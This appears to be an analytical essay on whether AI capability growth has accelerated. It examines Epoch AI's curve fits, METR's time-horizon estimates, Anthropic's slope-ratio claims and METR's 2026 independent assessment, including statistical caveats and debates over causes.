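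The constraints on the coefficients allow only the reasoning split and the piecewise line to fit a slowdown, so the comparison mainly tests for acceleration.

Epoch AI fitted each curve to the models released up to a cut-off date and measured its errors on later models, then added the next observation and repeated this. The first cut-off was January 2024 for the time horizon, June 2024 for the ECI, September 2024 for mathematics and January 2025 for WeirdML. The main measure was the root mean square error over the following six months, a period chosen in advance.

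The ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index showed strong evidence of acceleration relative to a single straight line fitted from 2023 onward. Across these three metrics, the model that performed best used separate trends for reasoning and non-reasoning models. Reasoning models started at a higher level and improved two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models. WeirdML was the exception because it had too little early data for a strong test.

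The split probably did well because it allows both a jump and a new slope. In the later ECI data, the two fitted lines are 4.7 points apart on the day o1-mini came out, which is about nine months of progress at the non-reasoning rate. A broken line without a jump has to make up that difference gradually, so it tends to steepen too early. This could help explain why the ECI break falls in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models. The split also handles the months when both kinds of model were coming out, since it sorts them by type instead of date.

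But the split also benefits from hindsight. In June 2024, a forecaster had no reasoning models to fit a second line to and couldn't have known that this distinction would matter. The split's success is better evidence about what happened than about how well the method would predict the next change. Epoch AI adds that the distinction isn't clean, since developers changed other things over the same few months.

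Several other accelerating curves performed nearly as well on individual metrics. To judge which ones were close to the best, Epoch AI repeated the comparison after dropping one observation at a time, or a tenth of the days for daily data. A curve joined the best-performing group if it beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these trials. Epoch AI calls this an approximate technique, not a formal test. Removing one model shows whether the ranking depends on that model, but not how much the ranking might change with a different set of models. The test periods also overlap, so one surprising release can affect the errors from many cut-offs.

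Acceleration in three of four metrics is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because all four cover largely the same models. The mathematics index includes FrontierMath, MATH Level 5 and a mock version of the AIME competition, and Ho and colleagues use all three, along with WeirdML, in their capability scores. The three metrics that accelerated are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where developers can train models by reinforcement learning because computers can check the answers. Epoch AI cautions that other skills may not have sped up as much.

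### METR's time horizon

A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human would take, at which it succeeds half the time. METR has about 230 tasks, and a model typically attempts each one eight times. The chance of success is modelled as

p = 1/(1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

where t is the length of the task, h is the time horizon and β is how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If horizons grow exponentially, the logarithm of h rises in a straight line over time, and the slope gives a doubling time.

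METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives very different doubling times depending on where the data start.

| Data from | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | about 6.5 months | 3.6-fold |
| 2023 | 131 days | 7-fold |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |

If the trend were a straight line, changing the starting date would affect the estimated doubling time only through noise. The steady fall in doubling time suggests that the trend curves upward, but it isn't a test for a bend, because the three periods overlap and choosing 2024 after looking at the plot would amount to searching for one. The shortest period also has the fewest models, and their results vary widely. On METR's older set of tasks, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a horizon of 162 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5, released five days later, reached 289 minutes, with a confidence interval from 109 to 1,225 minutes.

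### Analysis choices at the top of the range

In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted the success curves. A penalty on β had made all the curves too shallow. This tended to lower the 50% horizons of weak models and raise those of strong ones, which steepened the trend. The correction reduced recent horizons by up to 20%. If it reduced the horizon of the newest model in the 2024 series by the full 20%, left the oldest model's unchanged and changed the rest in proportion to their dates, the 89-day doubling time would lengthen to about 93 days. The mistake was therefore too small to have caused the apparent speed-up.

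Other choices matter more, such as the assumed shape of a model's success curve. This shape strongly affects the horizon estimate for a very capable model because the longest tasks take about 30 hours and there are few of them. METR tried several alternative shapes on Claude Opus 4.6, which had the longest horizon at the time.

| Analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Standard method | 12 hours |
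| All tasks under 15 minutes counted as successes | 9 hours |
| Adjusted for errors in estimated task lengths | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Private tasks only | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for errors in task lengths | 5 hours 20 minutes |

Counterintuitively, a better record on easy tasks lowers the horizon in the second row. The fitted curve drops more steeply when a few failures on easy tasks no longer flatten it, so it reaches 50% at a shorter task length. The result for private tasks is lower mainly because Claude Opus 4.6 did unusually well on five public AI research tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR thinks the high scores are legitimate.

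The adjustment for task lengths is very uncertain. METR often had to estimate how long a task would take a person, and about one estimate in five is off by more than a factor of four. The tasks that appear longest are likely to include many overestimates, which inflates the horizons of the strongest models.

The highest and lowest values in the table differ by about three and a half months of progress, even at the fastest of METR's three rates. These choices mostly lower the newest horizons and have less effect on older ones, so the standard method may exaggerate an upward bend near the end of the series. But METR considers the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than any of them. That choice often makes a horizon uncertain by a factor of two in each direction.

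### Equal fits and different futures

Even exact horizons would not determine the shape of the trend. The older METR results listed by Epoch AI, which predate the March 2026 correction, include 13 record models, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. The table shows three curves fitted to the logarithms of these models' horizons, and the horizon each curve predicts for two years after the last model.

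| Curve | Typical miss | Horizon in November 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 26% | 58 hours |
| Broken line, bending in August 2024 | 15% | 160 hours |
| Quadratic | 16% | 900 hours |

The straight line fits clearly worse than the broken line or the quadratic, which fit almost equally well. After Davies' correction for the breakpoint search, the broken line's improvement over the straight line has a P value of about 0.01, though much of this evidence depends on GPT-4, as it did for the ECI. Forecasts from the broken line and the quadratic differ by a factor of nearly six, so the evidence for a faster trend since 2023 is much stronger than the evidence for any particular future rate.

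The next record, from Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, did not settle the matter. The three curves predict between 4 and 6 hours for this model. The official figure of 12 hours is far above that range, but the figure for private tasks is much closer to it, and METR had changed its set of tasks in the meantime.

Including earlier data would help distinguish some curve shapes, since a curve that fits the years after 2023 may not fit GPT-2 and GPT-3. But if the trend really changed in 2024, the longer series would be harder to describe with one smooth formula. An analyst has to choose between more data and data more relevant to the current trend.

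### The case for a plateau

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argue that the same horizons are compatible with a slowdown. They fitted an S-shaped curve to 15 record models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The curve's inflection point, where growth in minutes starts to slow, was 6 June 2025. Its typical error was about 5 minutes, compared with 18 minutes for METR's exponential trend.

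This comparison favors the S-curve because it measures errors in minutes. METR fits its trend by minimizing errors in the logarithm of the horizon, which treats a 30% miss the same at any length. In squared minutes, a 30% miss for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max counts about 900 times as much as a 30% miss for GPT-4, so the S-curve mostly describes the last few models. The S-curve also has one more parameter than the exponential, and both curves' errors are measured on the data used to fit them. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not fair and not out of sample.

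Later results soon contradicted the simple S-curve. Such a curve reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point. The record time horizon in June 2025 was about an hour and a half, so an inflection then implies a ceiling of roughly three to three and a half hours. Claude Opus 4.5, released five days after the newest model in the data, had an estimated horizon of almost five hours. That estimate alone was too uncertain to refute the curve, but Claude Opus 4.6 exceeded the ceiling under every analysis in METR's table.

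Their second model, which is harder to dismiss, treats the horizon as the product of two S-curves, one for the base model and one for reasoning. Progress can then look exponential for years, because a new technology improves quickly as the old one levels off. The fitted inflection points are November 2024 for base models and June 2026 for reasoning. This model and METR's exponential trend give similar forecasts until about July 2026, after which the S-curves level off.

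The product model assumes that nothing comparable to reasoning follows. Ge and colleagues say that only knowledge of the field can settle this, and they describe continued exponential growth as plausible too. A curve fitted to past models can't show whether developers will find another technique, just as the broken power law could not predict a break before reaching it. Telling the two forecasts apart also requires tasks long enough to measure the newest models, and METR is running out of tasks that long.

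### Two biases of record-setting series

Keeping only record-setting models favors lucky scores, which can distort all of these trends. If progress is steady and both the scatter and the number of competing models stay constant, this selection raises the curve but barely changes its slope.

The number of competitors has grown, which tends to raise the record score even if the average model is no better. The best of five equally capable models scores on average 1.2 standard deviations above their mean, and the best of twenty scores 1.9 above it. If the standard deviation is 2 ECI points, going from five serious competitors to twenty raises the expected record by 1.4 points. That is small beside the reported change of 7 points a year, but it could matter for a smaller bend.

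Noise that shrinks over time has the opposite effect. In the later ECI data, the 90% interval is 9 points wide for GPT-4 but 4 for GPT-5.2 Pro. Lucky errors probably inflate the early records more, which raises the start of the curve and makes progress look slower than it was. The two effects may partly cancel out. Estimating the net effect requires simulating all the models and then applying the record filter, because simulating the records directly would miss both effects.

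More frequent releases can create a bend even when the scores have no noise. Suppose the best achievable model improves by 8 points a year. If companies release one model a year, the public record stays flat between releases and is on average 4 points behind what is possible. With monthly releases, the average lag is a third of a point. Moving from yearly to monthly releases therefore raises the public record by almost 4 points on average, which looks like faster progress while the change is under way.

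Plotting each model only on its release date avoids the flat stretches, but gives more weight to periods with many releases. In the analysis that found the April 2024 break, 12 of the 17 records came after January 2024.

Epoch AI checked for these problems by preparing its data in four ways: the record models only, all the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, the best score available each day, and a version that drew straight lines between successive records instead of leaving the score flat. The last of these removes the effect of faster release schedules. The main conclusions held in all four cases, so neither bias is likely to account for the whole acceleration.

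### Are the two series independent evidence?

Epoch AI found that growth in METR's time horizon also sped up, by 40% from October 2024, and presents this as consistent with the ECI break. The strength of this agreement as evidence depends on the source of the error.

The two series use different tests. METR uses its own tasks, most of them private, while the ECI combines dozens of benchmarks. A flawed benchmark or a badly estimated task length would normally affect only one series, so their agreement makes measurement error a less likely cause of the bend.

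The two curves use the same models. If GPT-4 was unusually strong for its date, it raises the early part of both curves and makes progress over the following year look slow in both. A company that releases a model early or late shifts the same point on both plots. Both also give weight to programming, where reinforcement learning has been especially useful, so a speed-up confined to such skills could appear in both. Multiplying the two P values, as one would for independent experiments, would greatly overstate the evidence.

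Ho and colleagues report that their capability scores explain 85% of the variance in the logarithm of the time horizon. That doesn't settle whether the two measures are independent, because any two measures that rise steadily over the same years will be strongly correlated, even if their deviations from trend are unrelated. A better check would be to subtract each trend and see whether the same models lie above both. With only about a dozen record models in common, the correlation between the deviations would be very uncertain.

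## Anthropic's slope ratio and METR's check of it

The bends in the last section became clear only long after they happened. Anthropic reported a bend in its own models' progress in April 2026, on the day it announced the model that caused it, so the claim could be tested against later models. The first figures are in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, which covers the model's abilities and risks. The company tracks its rate of progress because its safety policy sets a threshold at AI that compresses two years of progress into one. A doubling of the slope would cross that threshold only if AI caused the doubling.

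### Two lines and a ratio

Anthropic's internal version of the ECI, the AECI, draws on about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly Anthropic's own. Few models have results on both the public and the internal benchmarks, so the two sets are only weakly linked, and AECI scores are not comparable with public ECI scores.

To compute the slope ratio, Anthropic takes each of its models at its highest-scoring reasoning setting and drops any model that didn't beat all its predecessors. It then picks a break point, fits one line to the models before it and another to those after it, and divides the second slope by the first. It did this three times, with the break at each of the three models before Mythos Preview.

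With the break at Claude Opus 4.5, the slope rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a ratio of 1.86. With the break at Opus 4.6, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4, a ratio of 4.28. The third ratio was between these two.

The second slope in the ratio of 4.28 comes from only two models, Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released on 5 February, and Mythos Preview, which it announced on 7 April. Because these dates are two months apart, an error of one point in either score changes the slope by 6 points a year. The dates matter just as much. If Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview two months later, the second slope would have halved and the ratio would have been about 2.1. Anthropic's staff had already been using an early version since 24 February.

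The ratio of 1.86 uses a second line fitted to three models spread over four and a half months, so a one-point error in the Mythos Preview score changes that line's slope by only two or three points a year. Most of the line's steepness still comes from Mythos Preview. The range from 1.86 to 4.28 reflects only the choice of break point, so it is not a confidence interval.

### What the error bars leave out

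Anthropic's chart has error bars on the individual scores. They come from refitting the index 100 times, each time on a random 80% of the benchmarks, and taking the range that holds 95% of the results. This is a good way to check whether a score depends on a few benchmarks, but it understates the uncertainty because any two subsets share most of their benchmarks. For a simple average of independent benchmarks, the spread between 80% subsets is half the standard error (√(0.2/0.8) = 0.5). The AECI is more complicated than an average, but its error bars are probably too short for the same reason.

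Every refit also uses the same models and release dates, so the error bars leave out scatter from differences in training recipes. Resampling cannot correct a bias that most of the benchmarks share. Anthropic says its greatest uncertainty is the choice of benchmarks, because another reasonable set could make Mythos Preview look stronger or weaker.

Most of the benchmarks were too easy for Mythos Preview, so its score was less certain than those of earlier models. Hard tests have remained scarce. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) described public models as getting harder to measure.

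Anthropic also removed families of benchmarks and groups of models, and found the ratio relatively stable. In another check, it recomputed the whole index at each past release date, using the data available at the time, to see whether every new model looks like a break when it first appears. This is the right check for a method that looks for bends at the end of a series, but the card gives no false alarm rate. When Ho and colleagues simulated a similar rule, it gave a false alarm 38% of the time.

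### The model that could not count

Opus 4.7 came out nine days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. In the Opus 4.7 card, Anthropic fitted a line to the eight record-setting models up to Opus 4.6 and got a slope of 13.6 points a year. Opus 4.7 was about 1.0 point above the line, and Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above it. The earlier card gave a slope of 15.7 through Opus 4.6, so the baseline seems to be uncertain by more than 10%.

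Mythos Preview's 5.8-point gap above the trend line was probably more than noise. With eight evenly spaced earlier models, the gap has to exceed 3.1 times the estimated scatter to fall outside the 95% prediction interval, so the scatter must be below about 1.9 points. The earlier models seem to have followed the line more closely than that, since Anthropic describes the trend as steady. But one high point can't show whether the departure was a bend, a jump or an outlier.

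Opus 4.7 looked like evidence for a one-time jump. If Anthropic had become faster at improving models in general, Opus 4.7 should have been above the line too. Mythos Preview was the first of a new model family above Opus, and a move to bigger models could raise the score once without changing the slope. But the evidence was weak, because the two models were released nine days apart and must have been in development at the same time.

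The slope ratio excludes even this weak evidence because Opus 4.7 scored lower than Mythos Preview and so set no record. The old line, rising by 13.6 points a year, would take five months to climb 5.8 points. Until September, a new model exactly on the old trend would have fallen short of the record and been left out, so only models well above the trend could affect the ratio. A ratio computed from records alone therefore can't return to 1 in the months after a large jump, even if the old rate has resumed. Fitting all the main releases, or each model family separately, would avoid this.

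### METR's assessment

The blogger Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the figures from two later system cards (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement). The card for Opus 5.5, in September, put the speed-up at 1.5 or more, and the card for Haiku 5.5 put it at about 1.7. The estimate has changed as follows:

| Published | Speed-up | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | 4.28 | Mythos Preview card, break at Opus 4.6 |
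| April 2026 | 1.86 | Mythos Preview card, break at Opus 4.5 |
| September 2026 | at least 1.5 | Opus 5.5 card |
| By early November 2026 | about 1.7 | Haiku 5.5 card |
| November 2026 | 1.9 | METR, break in October 2025, unreleased models included |

The last row comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026. METR's staff worked on it at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. The passages Zvi quotes list benchmark scores for unreleased models, detailed figures on training compute, headcounts, internal surveys and about 15 interviews. METR takes no payment from AI companies, but they give it access to their models.

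METR estimates that AECI scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. It thinks Anthropic's overall progress on well-specified tasks is about twice as fast as it was from March 2024 to October 2025, but would not be surprised by a ratio of 1.3 or 3.

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's slope ratio of 1.9 is higher than the 1.7 in the Haiku 5.5 card because, according to METR, it added newer models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists these as Models 2, 3 and 4, which finished training between July and October, and also lists one model from 2022.

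The three recent models matter most because they come after the break. Zvi notes that with only the public models, one could still argue that progress jumped once at Mythos and otherwise continued at the same rate. He thinks the unreleased models make that argument untenable.

The LessWrong user dprkay (2026) points out in *dprkay's Shortform*, a page of short posts, that Model 2 and an early version of Model 3 have the same dates on METR's chart as two public models. dprkay suspects that the models in each pair share a pretrained model. If so, the four data points carry little more information than two. An analyst also has to date all the models in the same way. Mythos Preview was in internal use six weeks before its announcement, and a slope of 29 points a year adds more than 3 points in six weeks. Dating released models by their announcement and unreleased ones by the end of training would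 make the recent slope too steep.

The bend itself looks real if METR's interval accounts for the scatter between models as well as the choice of benchmarks. On a logarithmic scale, the estimate is 2.7 times as far from a ratio of 1, which would mean no bend, as it is from the interval's lower limit of 1.5. By the thresholds given earlier for eight points, a break found by searching has to be only about 1.6 times as many standard errors from zero as one fixed in advance, so METR's result would pass this stricter test.

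### A jump, a bend or both

If there had only been a jump, Anthropic's models would have kept improving at the old rate of 13.6 points a year after April, and the best model at the end of October would have been about 8 points above Mythos Preview. The newer trend on METR's chart rises by about 29 points a year, according to dprkay, which would put that model about 16 points above Mythos Preview.

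A slope of 29 is also almost exactly what Anthropic found in April with the break at Opus 4.5. The close match is partly luck, since the April figure came from three models and Anthropic may have recalibrated the index since. Still, the fit with the break at Opus 4.5 has held up, unlike the one with a slope of 67.4.

dprkay accepts that METR's assessment rules out a jump alone, but thinks a jump combined with a smaller bend fits about as well. dprkay had a Claude model redraw the chart without the smaller Sonnet models and with a jump at Mythos. The new slope was then 1.63 times the old one. Delaying the change of slope until ten weeks after the early version of Mythos Preview, to give researchers time to benefit from using it, raised this to 1.69. These are fits to points on a published chart, with no test of which is better.

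The distinction affects forecasts because a one-off gain from larger models won't repeat every year. It is also hard to settle. If the old slope was 15.5 points a year, ratios of 1.63 and 1.9 imply new slopes of about 25 and 29, so after another year the two forecasts would differ by only 4 points.

Judging by the Opus models, some of the recent slopes probably can't last. dprkay's line, fitted without the Mythos models, rises by 34.8 points a year. It would soon cross the line through the Mythos family, which rises by 27 to 29 points a year, so one of the two slopes must change. dprkay suggests that Opus was catching up because Anthropic could now train it on Mythos's outputs. A slope fitted to a few months of one family's results may therefore reflect only a temporary catch-up.

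dprkay also raises the possibility that the whole pattern is noise, given the size of the error bars. It would be easy to overstate this, since the departure has now persisted through several models. A subtler worry is that the index may tend to produce straight lines, because benchmark developers respond to new models and AI developers respond to new benchmarks. Two straight segments on the AECI chart might then be a smooth curve on a better scale.

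### A slow baseline and checkable tasks

METR warns that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, Infobae reports, which would raise the slope ratio by lowering its denominator. If a normal rate were 20 points a year, a slope of 29 would be only 1.45 times normal. The curve would still have bent, but part of the bend would be a return to an ordinary pace. METR's other comparison has the same weakness. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR found Anthropic had made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years before, which are the years that may have been slow.

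METR also cautions that the AECI measures tasks whose results are easy to check. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd notes that AECI scores agree fairly well with METR's time horizons, which would make sense if both depend heavily on programming. Their agreement is therefore not evidence of equal progress in work that is harder to grade. Todd used the relation between the two measures to estimate a 50% time horizon of about 40 hours for Mythos Preview, which is longer than any task in METR's set.

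Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that such measures greatly overstate what AI can do in practice. He cites internal OpenAI data showing that the length of real tasks AI completed 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October than forecasts based on METR's chart implied. This is a serious objection to reading benchmark scores as practical ability, but it bears less directly on the slope ratio. If an index exaggerates all progress by the same factor, the factor cancels when one slope is divided by another. The exaggeration would have to grow over time to produce a false bend. Naam believes it is growing, but he has little data from Anthropic, which has not published figures as detailed as OpenAI's. METR also sees evidence that AECI growth has sometimes understated the growth in real-world effects.

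### The public index

The record-setting reasoning models from all companies showed no significant bend in the public ECI at October 2025, though the index might be expected to show one if Anthropic's progress has nearly doubled in speed. After Mythos Preview appeared, Naam also had a Claude model convert Mythos Preview's score to the public scale, where the jump looked less impressive. That conversion is weak evidence, because at least one other score in it seems not to match the published figure, but it is still reasonable to ask why the public index doesn't show a clear speedup.

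One answer is that the public frontier and Anthropic's frontier are different curves. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* separated the public ECI by company after METR's report came out and found that each company sped up once, by about a factor of two. The 2024 bend came mostly from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models showed no bend that year but bent upward in late 2025, which is visible in the public scores without the AECI or any unreleased model.

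Both observations can be right, because a company that starts behind can speed up for some time without steepening the record curve. Its models only begin to set records when it catches up. Anthropic now sets many of the records, so if it keeps up its new rate, the public frontier should steepen as well. The public series is still too short to rule out that steepening.

### What caused it

A test for a bend can't identify its cause, which is what matters under Anthropic's policy. In April, Anthropic concluded that AI had not produced the bend. Its staff attributed the gains they could identify to human research, done with little help from the weaker models of the time. When they followed up early claims that Mythos Preview had made major research contributions by itself, they found that the contributions were smaller than claimed or of a different kind. Anthropic also pointed out that any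 AI help reflected in the slope up to Mythos Preview could only have come from earlier models.

Its last argument involved a conversion from productivity to progress. Technical staff reported that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. Experiments also need compute, so Anthropic estimated that doubling the overall rate of progress would take an uplift roughly ten times larger. If progress rises as a fixed power of productivity, that implies

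speed of progress = uplift^0.19

A fourfold uplift then speeds up progress by a factor of 1.3. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, put the figure at about 1.75, which implies an exponent of 0.4. By October, Anthropic's staff were reporting an uplift of about 12, which corresponds to a speedup of 1.6 with the first exponent and 2.7 with Greenblatt's. METR considers the survey answers very weak evidence, but even if they were exact, the effect of AI on progress would be very uncertain because the two exponents give such different results.

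METR reached a different conclusion in November, partly because it looked at a later period. It believes AI now accounts for most of the acceleration, but that other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, when the bend began. Infobae reports that METR puts AI's current share at about 80%, with great uncertainty. If that means 80% of the extra speed, Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times its old rate without AI. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

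nostalgebraist offers another explanation, that large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning simply reached Anthropic a year after it reached OpenAI. Nobody attributed OpenAI's speed-up in 2024 to coding agents, which were not good enough at the time, and Anthropic's looks much the same. The idea accounts well for the size and shape of both bends. To fit with METR's finding on compute, Anthropic would have had to move compute into reinforcement learning, or use it better, without increasing the total any faster than before. The company could check this from its own records.

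### What the redactions hide

Outsiders can't verify METR's check, because METR had to let Anthropic remove any non-public information from the report, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still state its main conclusions and disclose which ones depended on the removed evidence, but it acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal. Much of the removed evidence also had several plausible interpretations, and METR's team disagreed about some of it.

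Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said revealing what drives the speed-up would expose commercial secrets and could help other developers go faster, which would increase the risks that concern METR. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, and said Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks.

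The redactions weaken the argument about what caused any bend more than the argument that there was one. Anyone can refit the points on METR's chart, as dprkay did, but not the benchmark results from which Anthropic computed them. The rival explanations depend on compute, staffing and research results that only Anthropic and METR have seen. According to dprkay, two of the 11 researchers quoted in the report mentioned hiring as a major factor. Another favored a factor unrelated to AI, but Anthropic redacted what it was.
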